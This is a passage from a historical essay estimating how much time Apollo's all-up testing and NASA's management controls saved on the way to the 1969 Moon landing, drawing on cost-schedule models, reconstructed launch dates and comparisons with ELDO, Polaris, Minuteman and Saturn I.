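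(*NM* / *T*) × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … ), with *T* terms in the bracket.

Here *r* = *q*^(*N*/*T*) is the chance that every attempt in one period fails. The first factor is the cost of one period's work, and each term in the bracket is the chance that the team will still need that period.

Scherer's example has ten approaches with a 20 percent chance of success each, so the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Suppose also that each costs $1 million. If the team tries two at a time, *r* is 0.8² = 0.64, and the expected cost is 2 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 + 0.17), or about $5 million. The last column adds an invented overhead of $500,000 for every period in which the project is running:

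| Attempts at a time | Longest possible time | Average time | Expected cost | Cost with overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 periods | 4.5 periods | $4.5 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | 5 periods | 2.5 periods | $5.0 million | $6.2 million |
| 5 | 2 periods | 1.3 periods | $6.6 million | $7.3 million |
| 10 | 1 period | 1 period | $10.0 million | $10.5 million |

Excluding overhead, cutting the project's maximum length from ten periods to five costs about $500,000, while cutting it from two periods to one costs $3.4 million. The team can't finish in less than one period however much it spends, because each attempt takes that long even when fully staffed. A faster schedule wastes money on attempts that prove unnecessary. Scherer pointed out that the team also loses the chance to learn from early failures before choosing what to try next.

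Overhead can make a slow program cost more than a faster one. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, notes that a shorter program can have lower overhead costs. In the table, trying one approach at a time is cheapest only if overhead is excluded. Disher and Tischler similarly said that spending more on Apollo in the mid-1960s would bring the landing forward and lower the total cost. If they were right, the plan Mueller inherited was slower than the cheapest one.

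Apollo's own estimates loosely fit the rest of the curve. Saving the five months in Wiesner's memo would have cost about $65 million a month. Saving the one to two years in Disher and Tischler's estimate would have cost $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion, or between $75 million and $240 million a month. The larger saving was more expensive per month, as the theory predicts, but the two estimates assumed different plans, so they support the theory only weakly.

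Scherer derived his curve from algebra and tested it on invented cases. He wrote that measuring a real curve was exceptionally difficult because nobody runs the same development project twice at different speeds. His result that fast schedules are worth more when the expected benefits are larger still seems relevant to Apollo, because a government that badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union had good reason to pay for two injectors at once.

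### Money that comes too late

The curve describes a schedule that managers choose in advance. Extra money may do much less for a project that is already late. Frederick Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people have to learn the work, and the existing staff have to stop and teach them. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 45 in a team of ten to 190 in a team of twenty.

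Suppose ten engineers have one month of work left when ten more join them. The newcomers contribute nothing in their first month and take up half of the original team's time. At the end of that month half of the work remains, and twenty people need about another week to finish it, so the extra staff have delayed the project. If the job had six months left, the same ten newcomers would cut it to less than four. This calculation ignores the extra coordination a larger team needs, which would lengthen the schedule in both cases.

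Brooks relied mainly on his own experience with software, and building rocket stages is different work. But his argument is a reason to look at when Apollo's money arrived. NASA's staff had more than tripled by 1964, while most of the Saturn V was still in development. NASA could also add people late without crowding the existing team, as it did when Rocketdyne worked on its own injector separately from Bell.

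### Well-funded programs that ran late

Many expensive programs have finished late, which is hard to explain if money sets the date. In a study of defense procurement, Williamson reports a correlation of 0.57 between schedule overruns and cost overruns in weapons programs. This does not contradict Scherer's curve, which compares different plans for the same project. Across projects, technical trouble tends to make the work both slower and more expensive, so late projects often cost the most. This seems to have happened to Gemini in 1963, when its cost rose and its schedule slipped, though Holmes blamed part of the delay on the refusal of extra money.

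An Air Force study described by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that technical problems were the most frequent cause of trouble in Air Force programs before 1970. In the 1970s the main cause became program instability, partly because the Air Force had expected more money than it got. Apollo mostly avoided such instability during its development years, which supports the money explanation, but steady funding still left it exposed to technical problems.

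Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the moon, shows that a public deadline is not enough by itself. The White House wanted a landing by 2024. Mother Jones' *Flying to the Moon Will Cost $50 Billion* (2020) quotes a report on an inspector general's finding that the rocket and spacecraft could cost $50 billion, up from NASA's earlier figure of $35 billion. The inspector general blamed NASA's lax oversight and Boeing's poor performance. By March 2026, Dreier gave 2028 as the date of the first landing. He thinks funding was the problem because Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year in inflation-adjusted money with no early surge, while Apollo peaked at about $42 billion. Artemis is therefore a poor example of a well-funded program.

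The first and second stages of Apollo's Saturn V make a better comparison because they had the same deadline, the same top government priority and the same funding agency. Boeing recovered from its early delays on the first stage, but North American delivered the second stage late, during the best-funded years NASA had ever had.

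## How many months all-up testing saved

The Saturn V's second stage, the S-II, was late, which limits how much time all-up testing can have saved. Under the older plan, NASA could have launched the first stage alone while it waited for the S-II, so an extra flight might have taken place during months that the all-up program spent waiting. The landing came less than six months before the deadline, so NASA would have missed it without Mueller's decision if all-up testing saved a year, but would probably have met it anyway if the saving was two months.

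### The published estimates

Few writers estimate how many months all-up testing saved. The editors who reprinted Mueller's memo for NASA wrote that his decision accelerated the program by "at least several months", but they did not explain how they reached this figure. In *Stages to Saturn*, Bilstein supposes that without all-up testing NASA would have flown the first stage alone, then two live stages, then three, and finally the whole rocket with its spacecraft. He estimates that this would have taken four flights and about 12 extra months of preparation and analysis. All-up testing needed one of those flights anyway, so the other three would have added about four months each, the same spacing as in Holmes's plan.

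Von Braun said that the landing could not have come as early as 1969 without all-up testing. Armstrong landed 164 days before the end of that year, so if von Braun was right, all-up testing saved at least 164 days, or about five and a half months. *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*, a forum post that quotes him, claims that the old plan would have pushed the landing well into the 1970s, but it gives no calculation, so it adds little.

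All of these figures are much smaller than the roughly 28 months between the actual landing and Disher and Tischler's forecast of late 1971. Even Bilstein's 12 months would explain less than half of the difference. The forecast also assumed a limited budget and two scheduled flights for every mission.

### Rebuilding the schedule

A better estimate has to allow for the dates when the stages were really available. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the dates when the first, second and third stages are ready, and let τ be the shortest time between launches. Stage-by-stage flights then take place at

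*t*₁ = *r*₁

*t*₂ = max(*t*₁ + τ, *r*₂)

*t*₃ = max(*t*₂ + τ, *r*₃)

Each launch can't happen until the previous one has flown and its own new stage is ready. The third launch is the first to fly the complete rocket. An all-up program flies the complete rocket as soon as all three stages are ready, so the time saved is *t*₃ minus the latest of the three ready dates.

This needs several assumptions:

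- Stages are ready when they reach the Cape. Getting from there to launch takes equally long for every rocket, so it cancels out of the comparison.
- Every test flight succeeds.
- Dummy stages and spare first stages are available when NASA needs them.
- The contractors deliver on the dates they really did.

The results below are arithmetic from these assumptions and do not come from any historian.

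According to NASA, the third stage of AS-501 reached the Cape on 14 August 1966, the first stage on 12 September and the second stage, the S-II, on 21 January 1967. Suppose that stage-by-stage testing adds one live stage per flight, starting with the first stage, and that flights are at least 2.3 months apart, the average interval from Apollo 8 to Apollo 11. The first flight is then ready on 12 September. The second could be ready by 21 November but has to wait for the S-II until 21 January, and the third is ready on 1 April. An all-up flight is ready on 21 January, so all-up testing saves 2.3 months. Adding the nine and a half months that AS-501 spent at the Cape after its S-II arrived puts the three stage-by-stage launches in July 1967, November 1967 and January 1968.

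If launches are five months apart, roughly the gap between AS-501 and AS-502, the second is ready on 12 February and the third on 12 July, so all-up testing saves 5.7 months.

When the second stage arrives last, *d* months after the first, the formula reduces to

saving = τ + max(0, τ − *d*).

If both stages arrive together, all-up testing saves two intervals between launches. Each month that the second stage is late reduces the saving by a month, until only one interval is left. For AS-501, the delay, *d*, was 4.3 months. At the faster pace, the first flight would have added no time, because NASA could have flown it before the S-II was ready.

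The second flight would have needed another first stage, and the one for AS-502 did not reach the Cape until 13 March 1967. If the second launch had to wait for that stage, all-up testing would have saved more time. It would also have saved one more interval if NASA had otherwise added a fourth flight to test the spacecraft, as Bilstein supposes.

| Version of the older plan | Months saved, launches 2.3 months apart | Months saved, launches 5 months apart |
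| --- | --- | --- |
| All stages ready together | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Real arrival dates for AS-501 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Real dates, and the second launch waits for another first stage | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Real dates, and a fourth flight adds the spacecraft | 4.6 | 10.7 |

The five-month column is probably more accurate for 1967. NASA reached the faster pace only after it had trained its crews on several Saturn Vs, and testing the assembled AS-501 took almost four months, according to The Space Review. Crews would also have had to alter the launch site between launches of partial rockets.

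Without all-up testing, the first launch could have come earlier than AS-501 did, which would reduce the saving. According to American Spacecraft, all-up testing caused some of AS-501's delay because it required more preparation before launch. A first stage flown under dummy upper stages would have needed less checking and no real spacecraft. It would therefore have avoided the wiring inspection after the fire and the search for another service module after a fuel tank ruptured in the original one in October 1966. With launches five months apart, an earlier first launch would reduce the saving from 5.7 months toward five.

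So all-up testing probably brought the first complete Saturn V flight forward by about five to seven months. That estimate fits "at least several months" and is about half of Bilstein's figure.

### From the first complete flight to the landing

Those months would have brought the landing forward by the same amount only if the rocket had stayed on the critical path until the landing. By late 1968 the lunar module was further behind than the rocket. Apollo 8 launched without a lunar module on 21 December 1968, and the first crewed one flew 72 days later on Apollo 9. If the Saturn V had been up to 72 days late, NASA could have skipped Apollo 8 and still flown Apollo 9 on the same date.

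The next table adds the delays to the landing mission's actual launch date, 16 July 1969, assuming that the spacing between the later flights stays the same.

| Delay to the Saturn V | Landing mission launches, with Apollo 8 | Landing mission launches, without Apollo 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 months | Late September 1969 | Mid-July 1969 |
| 4.0 months | Mid-November 1969 | Early September 1969 |
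| 5.7 months | Early January 1970 | Late October 1969 |
| 6.7 months | Early February 1970 | Late November 1969 |

NASA would have missed the deadline only in the two slower cases that included Apollo 8, and in one of them by about a week. Dropping Apollo 8 would have been a real sacrifice, since Apollo 10 would then have been the first crewed flight to the moon, but NASA would surely have considered it if it was about to miss the deadline.

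These dates assume that the second complete Saturn V would have had the same failures as AS-502 and that the repairs would have taken as long, but the faults might have appeared sooner. AS-502 used the second S-II that North American delivered to the Cape. In a stage-by-stage program, that S-II would have flown on the third launch, between January and April 1968 on the dates above. Its engine trouble would have appeared at most a few weeks later than it actually did, and possibly earlier. The true delay could therefore be smaller than the table shows.

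### A crew on the seventh Saturn V

All-up testing also let NASA count the first two flights toward man-rating the rocket. Mueller's official 1963 schedule put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V, as did the older plan, according to the forum post. The first crew actually flew on the third Saturn V, and the landing came on the sixth. If the first crew had flown on the seventh and the landing had still come three flights later, it would have been on the tenth.

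NASA officially scheduled the tenth Saturn V launch for October 1968. Ten launches spaced 2.3 months apart, starting with AS-501 in November 1967, would have reached the tenth at the end of July 1969, two weeks after Apollo 11 launched. But NASA could not have kept up that pace in 1968. AS-502 flew almost five months after AS-501, and AS-503 flew more than eight months after that.

If instead the first three Saturn Vs had flown on their real dates and the rest had followed 2.3 months apart, the tenth would have launched in late April 1970, nine months after Apollo 11 and almost four months after the deadline. An uncrewed third flight might have launched earlier than Apollo 8 did, because it would not have had to wait for a crew or for the results of Apollo 7. But for a landing by the end of 1969, the third flight would have had to launch by about 24 August 1968, and NASA was still testing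 the fixes for the problems on AS-502 that month.

The nine-month saving comes mostly from deciding how many successful flights are enough. It cannot be added to the five to seven months above, because the older plan's seven flights already included the partial rockets. It also explains only a third of the 28 months in Disher and Tischler's forecast. With five months between launches after AS-503, the tenth Saturn V would have flown in November 1971, which matches Disher and Tischler's date. This is probably a coincidence, because they allowed up to four crewed flights a year.

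Even in late 1967, NASA had not settled on a landing with the sixth Saturn V. On 4 November, five days before AS-501 flew, it published a schedule with six Apollo flights in 1968 and five in 1969. The fourth volume of *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Ertel, Newkirk and Brooks, 1978) lists AS-503 in that schedule as a third uncrewed test and AS-504 as the first Saturn V with a crew. AS-505 to AS-508 would practice for the moon or simulate the mission, and the landing would come on AS-509 at the earliest. All-up testing had already been in force for four years. In 1968 NASA put a crew on AS-503 and shortened the series of practice flights, which cut three Saturn V flights from the plan before the landing. At the 1969 pace, those flights would have taken about seven months.

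### What went wrong on AS-502

The case for putting a crew on the third flight depended partly on AS-502, which launched without astronauts on 4 April 1968. The flight evaluation of AS-501 had found no malfunction that harmed the mission, but AS-502 had problems in each of its three stages.

After about two minutes the first stage developed pogo, at about five cycles a second. Accounts of its duration range from under ten seconds to about thirty. The shaking in the command module reached plus or minus 0.6 g, according to *Race with the Decade*, while the limit for Gemini crews had been 0.25 g. A piece of the lunar module's adapter also came off. The emergency detection system registered one of the two signals that together would have required an abort.

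The second stage ran normally for about four and a half minutes. One of its five J-2 engines then lost thrust and shut down, and a healthy engine shut down about a second later. To compensate, the other three burned about a minute longer and the third stage about 30 seconds longer. The spacecraft reached an orbit of 178 by 367 kilometers instead of a circular one at 160 kilometers. Two orbits later the third stage failed to restart, which would have kept a lunar mission from reaching the moon.

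Controllers instead fired the spacecraft's own engine for 442 seconds to send the craft out to 22,200 kilometers. This left too little fuel to test the heat shield at full speed. The command module came back about 1,270 meters per second slower than planned and landed 80 kilometers from its target.

Marshall Space Flight Center counted nine of the 16 primary objectives as fully met, six as partly met and the third-stage restart as a failure. Mueller and Phillips judged the flight as a whole not to have been a success. Von Braun said a crew would have come home safely, but nobody could go to the moon with three engines out.

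### How NASA fixed the rocket

The engine failures were harder to understand than the pogo because the fuel lines broke only in a vacuum. Each line had a bellows, a flexible section like an accordion, which vibrated until it broke. Rocketdyne replaced the bellows with bends that let the line expand and contract.

The pogo came from two vibrations at nearly the same frequency. The F-1 engines pulsed at about 5.5 cycles a second. The rocket's natural frequency changed as it burned propellant, and it peaked at 5.25 about 125 seconds into the flight. The two vibrations then reinforced each other. NASA also found that it had accidentally tuned two engines to the same frequency, which probably made the pogo worse.

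The engineers planned to shift the engines' frequency away from the rocket's by putting helium in the oxygen lines. Rocketdyne injected helium in six engine tests in California, and the oscillations grew in four of them. Marshall also tried helium and saw no oscillation. Both then successfully tested a different arrangement, in which helium filled a cavity in a valve above each engine and cushioned surges in the oxygen. Lee James, by then the Saturn V manager, said that at one point 1,000 engineers were working on pogo.

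*What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* attributes the adapter's missing pieces to pogo, but *Moonport* reports general agreement that pogo and the damage were not directly related. A Houston engineer found that heat had built up pressure and moisture inside the adapter's panels until one blew out. NASA drilled holes to let the pressure escape and covered the outside with cork. The heat explanation seems more likely, since it came out of the investigation and accounts for the damage.

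NASA test-fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new fuel lines in August 1968, less than five months after the flight. Engineers ran one last test of the pogo fix, on another first stage, on 18 December, three days before Apollo 8 launched. Grau had also persuaded von Braun to let his laboratory recheck the whole rocket after the contractors seemed ready to approve it. Grau's staff spent several more weeks on this and found many small mistakes.

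The repairs probably did not delay the landing, because the lunar module was later still.

### Whether two flights were enough

In September 1967, before any Saturn V had flown, Gilruth wrote to Mueller arguing for a third uncrewed launch to "help assure launch vehicle maturity prior to manning". He also wanted four or five kinds of crewed mission before a landing, and warned that "the probability of landing on the moon before 1970 is not high". Ertel and colleagues date the letter to 19 September. The next day Houston proposed the lettered sequence of missions that NASA later shortened.

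The November schedule included the third uncrewed flight that Gilruth wanted. NASA decided within weeks of AS-501's success that AS-503 would instead carry a crew if AS-502 went well. AS-502 went badly, but NASA kept the option open. On 24 April 1968 Phillips recommended preparing AS-503 for a crew, with the possibility of reverting to an uncrewed flight. The launch center prepared both a dummy spacecraft and a real one. Mueller did not formally recommend a crew until the autumn, after reviewing each problem and its repair.

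A third uncrewed flight would not have delayed the landing much. NASA could have flown it in the autumn of 1968 while it waited for the lunar module, and then flown Apollo 9, 10 and 11 on their actual dates. The extra flight would have used up Apollo 8's rocket. If NASA had still wanted a crewed trip around the moon before it tried the lunar module, the landing would have slipped by about 2.3 months, to late September 1969.

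The extra flight would have added very little statistical evidence of the rocket's reliability. A rocket that failed half the time would get through two flights without a failure one time in four, and three flights one time in eight. The rocket's later record doesn't settle how reliable it was either. Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 6 the Saturn V that almost failed* (2018) notes that none of the 13 Saturn Vs suffered a catastrophic failure that lost the whole mission. But a rocket with a one-in-ten chance of such a failure on each flight would get through 13 flights without one about a quarter of the time.

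The better argument for stopping at two uncrewed flights is that engineers understood what had gone wrong. They broke the same fuel lines on the ground, explained why earlier tests had missed the problem, and then fired the repaired stages. A third uncrewed flight could have confirmed the repairs and might have exposed another fault.

NASA was lucky that AS-502 carried a test article with the lunar module's shape and weight. AS-501 had carried a simple weight instead, and its pogo had reached only about a tenth of a g. The different distribution of mass on AS-502 made the vibration much stronger. Had NASA used the simple weight again, it might have learned about severe pogo only on the third flight, with three astronauts aboard. An extra flight with the wrong payload could also have missed the problem.

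A catastrophic failure would have changed all these estimates. The Apollo 11 astronaut Michael Collins thought that a problem with either spacecraft could have been fixed in months, but that recovering from the explosion of a Saturn V on a test flight would have taken several years. If such a failure cost 36 months and all-up testing saved six, raising the chance of failure by about 17 percentage points would have cancelled the average saving. Nobody at NASA could estimate that chance in 1963. But an explosion on the pad was possible under either plan, and the older plan involved more launches, so it is not clear that all-up testing made a delay of years more likely.

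## Whether the management controls sped the work or slowed it

All-up testing cut the number of rockets NASA had to launch. The controls that Phillips brought from the Air Force added work to every rocket, because engineers had to write specifications, get changes approved and prepare for reviews. The controls could still have brought the landing forward if they prevented failures that would have delayed it by more than the added work did.

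### Johnson's case for the controls

In *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson calls systems management "a bureaucracy for innovation". The Air Force had built its first long-range missiles quickly and with little heed to cost, and for a time more than half of them failed. By 1959 Congress was asking why. Engineers responded with stricter tests and inspections, and managers with closer cost accounting. Johnson says the result was an expensive but reliable product whose cost managers could predict. His main claim is therefore about reliability and predictability, though he also says systems management was meant to produce new technology rapidly.

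Greater reliability alone can save time. Suppose a program needs two successful test flights before it can carry a crew, launches are four months apart, and each launch has an even chance of success. The program would need four launches on average, or 16 months. If better controls raised the chance of success to 90 percent, it would need an average of about 2.2 launches. The controls could then lengthen the gap between launches to 7.2 months without delaying the program.

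Johnson's clearest figure for time saved comes from a case where the Air Force removed controls. In 1955 General Schriever's missile office needed 38 approvals or concurrences to develop its test facilities. New rules sent all its decisions to a single committee, which reviewed one plan a year. By 1958 managers had cut the lead time for industrial facilities from 251 days to 43. This is good evidence for giving one program office real authority, but not for change boards or specifications.

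### Europe's rocket

Johnson's main comparison is with the European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Its rocket, Europa I, had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage, and Italy supplied the test satellite. ELDO's central staff could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and the member countries shared as little technical data as they could.

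The first time the Germans and Italians connected their parts, the joining rings had different diameters. One flight failed when the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other at separation. ELDO had flown the British stage successfully by itself, but every multistage flight failed. Johnson blames interfaces for all but one of these failures. The fourth failure in a row came on 3 July 1969, 13 days before Apollo 11 launched.

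ELDO's last rocket, Europa 2, exploded two and a half minutes into its only flight in November 1971. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* reports that investigators blamed the way the parts were joined rather than the parts themselves. *Europa 2*, from the French space agency CNES, attributes the explosion to a malfunction in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. Both can be true, since a sound unit can malfunction if engineers connect it badly to the rest of the rocket.

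This is strong evidence that somebody has to control the interfaces when several organizations build one rocket. But much else differed between ELDO and Apollo:

- **Authority.** NASA paid all its main contractors and could order them to change their hardware. An interface document is worth little if nobody can make both sides follow it.
- **Money and commitment.** Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, describe how Britain threatened to leave ELDO in 1965–66 and won concessions. Venditti (2019) adds that the larger governments doubted that they could play a significant part in space.
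- **Purpose.** Britain's first stage was a leftover missile that needed a new use, while Apollo had a president's deadline.
- **Experience.** Von Braun's team had worked together on large rockets since the V-2. ELDO's members joined partly to learn from their neighbors.

ELDO also adopted some American methods, but haphazardly, and it lacked the authority to apply them consistently. Because ELDO had little of the authority or the methods that Apollo had, comparing the two can't show how much Phillips's system added to what NASA already had in 1963.

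A comparison within Europe removes some of these differences. In its review of Johnson's book, NASA (2013) notes that the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) borrowed NASA's practices and built a series of scientific satellites. In his first letter to his ESRO counterpart, the American manager asked to start work immediately on the interface between the European satellite and the American rocket. But a small satellite is much easier to build than a three-stage rocket, and ESRO had its own failures, including the Large Astronomical Satellite, which it abandoned as costs rose and budgets shrank.

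### What PERT did for Polaris

The Navy's Polaris missile program is the best-known success story for PERT, a network scheduling method. According to Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, the Navy developed and fielded Polaris between 1955 and 1960 under a Special Projects Office led by Admiral William Raborn. Other organizations then copied its methods.

Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, studied how the program's supporters dealt with the rest of the government. He concluded that PERT was as much a way to protect the program from outside interference as an effective management tool. Laufer (2014) quotes a blunter passage, where Sapolsky wrote that "it mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed" as long as certain people believed they did. His evidence was that the Polaris office won its bureaucratic fights for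 money and priority and kept the comptrollers and auditors away.

Laufer also quotes two later scholars, Davies and Hobday, who went further, writing that the Navy did not use PERT to build Polaris and that the office used it mainly "to impress visitors". They credited leadership, good management and shared commitment. In *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (2012), Engwall reviewed Sapolsky's book forty years after it appeared and thought the book deserved more credit than it had received.

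PERT could still have helped, even if its dates were wrong. A program that keeps auditors away may well move faster, as Schriever's did once it needed fewer approvals. But if PERT helped in this way, other organizations that copied the charts would not get the same benefit.

Apollo's centers used paperwork for protection too. *Command Modules and Program Changes* recounts that when NASA hired General Electric to help integrate the vehicle, Houston's Apollo manager warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without an approved work order. Some people at the centers thought the company was spying for headquarters, so the rule was probably as much about controlling the program as keeping good records.

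Studies of other projects give little support to the claim that PERT saves time. The largest is *Determinants of Project Success*, which NASA paid for. Murphy, Baker and Fisher (1974) sent a questionnaire to 3,408 people with project experience and got 646 usable replies, each about one recently finished project. They concluded that PERT and similar methods contributed little to success compared with other factors. Adequate controls helped, but excessive ones caused delays, red tape and superficial reports.

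Their evidence is limited because half of the respondents had managed the projects they were rating, and a manager whose project went well is likely to remember the controls as adequate. Fewer than one in five people surveyed replied, and the study's measure of success covered more than finishing early.

*Factors Affecting the Successful Application of PERT/CPM Systems in a Government Organization* covers 18 almost identical government units whose work seemed ideal for PERT and CPM. Only four used the methods successfully, and success depended mostly on the rank of the person who introduced them and the reason that person gave. Griffith searched the published research for evidence that scheduling tools improve projects and found very little.

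### The cost of approving changes

Change boards delayed work more directly, because nobody could make a significant change until the board had met. George Low reported in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, a NASA collection, that Houston's spacecraft board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and considered 1,697 changes. It approved 1,341 and rejected 356, or 21 percent. He attributed the low rejection rate to the review that proposals went through beforehand.

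The board met about once every eight days. If the meetings were evenly spaced, a proposal finished at a random time would have waited about four days on average for the next one. That wait was probably short compared with the time needed to design the change, work out its cost and check it with other contractors.

Even without formal management controls, engineers would have had to do much of the same work. A review that takes *t* weeks saves time on average if *pr* is greater than *t*, where *p* is the chance that an unreviewed change would clash with another part and *r* is the number of weeks needed to fix the clash. A two-week review saves time if one change in four would cause ten weeks of rework, because it avoids 2.5 weeks of rework on average. It wastes time if only one in ten would, because the average falls to one week. This is a reason to send changes that affect several organizations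 to a board and let contractors settle the rest, as NASA tried to do.

The effect of the controls also depended on when they were introduced. According to American Spacecraft, Houston set up a change panel in 1963 but gave it little authority because the spacecraft's design was still changing so much. Joseph Shea, Houston's Apollo manager, established a stronger board in late 1964. Mueller revived the board above it at about the same time, partly to speed up manufacturing. Strict control in 1963 would probably have slowed the design, because engineers were still finding out what they needed to build.

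### The Phillips review

The strongest test of the controls came at North American Aviation, where Phillips and his team reviewed work on the command module and the S-II from 22 November to 6 December 1965. Their findings, which Phillips (1965), in *Phillips Report*, sent to the company's president, Lee Atwood, on 19 December, were severe:

- **The S-II.** North American had rescheduled the first firing of a complete stage five times, for a total delay of more than a year. Its cost estimate for the ten stages had more than tripled, even though NASA had cut the amount of hardware.
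- **The command module.** The first spacecraft meant for a crew was more than a year late, although NASA had dropped seven spacecraft from the deliveries due by the end of 1965.
- **Organization.** Each department set its own tasks, schedule and budget. The program managers directly controlled less than half of the labor on their own programs.
- **Change control.** The engineers weren't following the configuration management procedures that the company had agreed with NASA.
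- **Workmanship.** NASA inspectors found many faults that the company's inspectors had missed. Hardware left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do.

Phillips also thought that the company could do the work better with fewer people. He reported that managers changed their plans to match what they had achieved. A schedule revised this way can never show a delay, however good the network behind it.

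In a letter to Atwood on the same day, Mueller regretted not having been more insistent fifteen months earlier, when the two men had discussed the warning signs and the possibility of moving the S-II to another division. He now expected the S-II to delay the first Saturn V by three to nine months. The rocket flew ten months late, so his forecast was fairly good, although the S-II didn't cause all of the delay.

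Phillips asked for a reply by the end of January 1966 and planned to send the team back in March. He recommended delaying an incentive contract for the S-II until the company had the program under control. The S-II test stage still exploded in May 1966, and the first flight stage did not reach the Cape until January 1967.

The command module did not recover either. In December 1965 Mueller already doubted that North American could support the first crewed flight in October 1966. The flight had been rescheduled for February 1967 when the fire killed its crew, and investigators then found the same poor workmanship and quality control that Phillips had reported. The main technical problems Phillips had named in the module were electrical power, the main engine, structural strength and weight, so his review did not predict the fire. The programs might have been even later without the review,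 but there is no sign that it recovered any lost time.

NASA had more success with the lunar module's ground test equipment, which Grumman got back on schedule within months of the June 1966 review. But Grumman had one late item to fix, while Phillips was asking North American to change how a whole division worked. Attention and extra labor also speed up ground equipment more easily than a tank that nobody yet knows how to weld reliably.

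Phillips seems to have understood that his own system could be too slow. He told North American to develop a shortcut for problems that were holding up the program and to meet the normal requirements afterward.

### The 1967 limit on changes

By March 1967 the first Saturn V, AS-501, was at the Cape with about 1,200 listed problems. Work teams planned to clear 80 a day, which would have taken 15 working days if nothing else had gone wrong. More generally, a team that clears *c* items a day while *a* new ones arrive will finish a list of *N* items in

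*N* / (*c* − *a*) days.

With 40 new items a day, the same list would take 30 days to clear, and with 70 it would take 120. Cutting the number of new items can therefore save far more time than expected, especially when the team is barely keeping up. Every optional improvement adds to the list because crews have to install it, inspect it and often repeat a test.

In late June, soon after crews had taken the rocket apart to inspect the S-II's welds, NASA headquarters told the centers to limit changes on AS-501 to those "mandatory for safety or mission success". The rocket went to the pad two months later. Nobody seems to have counted the changes that the centers refused because of the directive, so its effect on the schedule is unknown. Most of the delay had already built up by then, and headquarters would have had little need for the directive if the boards had been keeping optional changes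 out.

The limit still allowed changes. By Low's figures for the spacecraft, which begin in the same month, his board approved more than 50 changes a month over the next two years. Many of these must have come from the redesign after the fire.

### Which controls saved time

Of the management controls, interface control has the best evidence of speeding the work. ELDO repeatedly lost rockets to failures where one country's hardware met another's, and each failure meant building and launching another rocket. Apollo's controls did not catch every error. On AS-502, a shutdown signal for one S-II engine reached its neighbor, but that mistake was inside a single stage, and the engine failures on that flight did not come from a mismatch between contractors. The time saved cannot be estimated in months, partly because NASA's centers were already working on their interfaces before Phillips arrived.

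Change control probably saved time late in the program, when each change meant repeating work on hardware that was already built. The evidence for reviews is mixed, since Grumman recovered and North American did not. Managers also needed reviews to find out whether contractors were following change control.

The evidence that management controls sped the work is weakest for schedule networks. Mueller had seen the danger signs on the S-II by September 1964, more than two years before the stage reached the Cape, but this did not make it arrive sooner. Knowing about the delay did let the launch team plan to test the rest of the rocket while waiting for the stage.

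## All-up testing in other rocket programs

All-up testing probably brought the first complete Saturn V flight forward by five to seven months, but NASA had advantages that many other programs lacked. It could pay for years of ground tests, and the rocket's third stage had already flown on three Saturn IBs in 1966. According to Bilstein, engineers deliberately burst one of those stages in orbit, and the wall between its tanks held until the pressure difference was more than three times what they expected in normal use. So only the two lower stages were new to flight in 1967. Other programs also launched complete rockets from the start, and their records give some idea of whether the method generally saves time.

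### Minuteman and Titan II

NASA's histories differ on which missile first used all-up testing. Bilstein credits the Titan II, an Air Force missile with two liquid-fuel stages, while another NASA history credits the Minuteman. The launch dates support the Minuteman, which first flew on 1 February 1961, more than a year before the Titan II. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole*, that flight was the first time the United States had tested every stage and system of a major missile on an initial launch. Bilstein could still be right that the Titan II came first in planning, since the Air Force may have written all-up testing into its development plan before the Minuteman flew.

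According to Time's *defense closing the gap*, the Air Force decided only in 1960 to skip the usual flight tests of components for the Minuteman, because tethered firings at Edwards Air Force Base in California had gone so well. The firings began cautiously, and the Air Force Test Center's *September 15, 1959* reports that the first silo test, in September 1959, used a full-size missile with dummy second and third stages and only a few seconds of fuel. The Air Force approved production of the first 150 missiles in March 1960, eleven months before the first flight.

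Phillips was at the launch consoles for that flight, which followed two aborted attempts, according to the National Park Service. The missile sent its reentry package about 4,600 miles, but the first one fired from a silo at the Cape exploded that August. Strategic Air Command received its first missiles on 11 December 1962, 22 months after the first launch, according to the U.S. Space Force's *2nd Gen Ballistic Missiles*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minuteman Turns 40* has the first squadron in place a year earlier, but that is probably when the Air Force set up the unit, before it had any missiles.

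The Titan II was an enlarged Titan I, which the Air Force had flown with a dummy second stage in 1959, so its designers already had flight data on a similar rocket. Both stages of the Titan II worked on its first launch, in March 1962, but the first stage developed pogo. The second stage had problems on two of the next three flights. In December engineers tried a fix that made the pogo worse and shut the first stage down early. The first squadron still went into service in June 1963, about 15 months after the first launch. The Air Force could accept some shaking in a missile, but NASA could not accept it with Gemini astronauts on board, so the Titan II was ready for use as a missile well before it was ready for Gemini.

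### The Saturn I

The Saturn I is the best example of the older method working well. NASA launched it four times between October 1961 and March 1963 with only the first stage live, and flew the first live second stage in January 1964. NASA declared the rocket operational after the seventh flight, in September 1964, three launches earlier than planned but 35 months after the first launch.

The partial flights were useful. On the first, the propellants sloshed more than engineers had expected, so they added baffles to the tanks from the third rocket onward. On the fourth, they shut down one of the eight engines on purpose after 100 seconds, and the other seven compensated. On the sixth, in 1964, an engine failed at 117 seconds when the teeth stripped off a gear in its fuel pump, but the rocket still reached orbit. Engineers had already decided to widen those teeth after ground tests, and the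 new gears were due on the next rocket.

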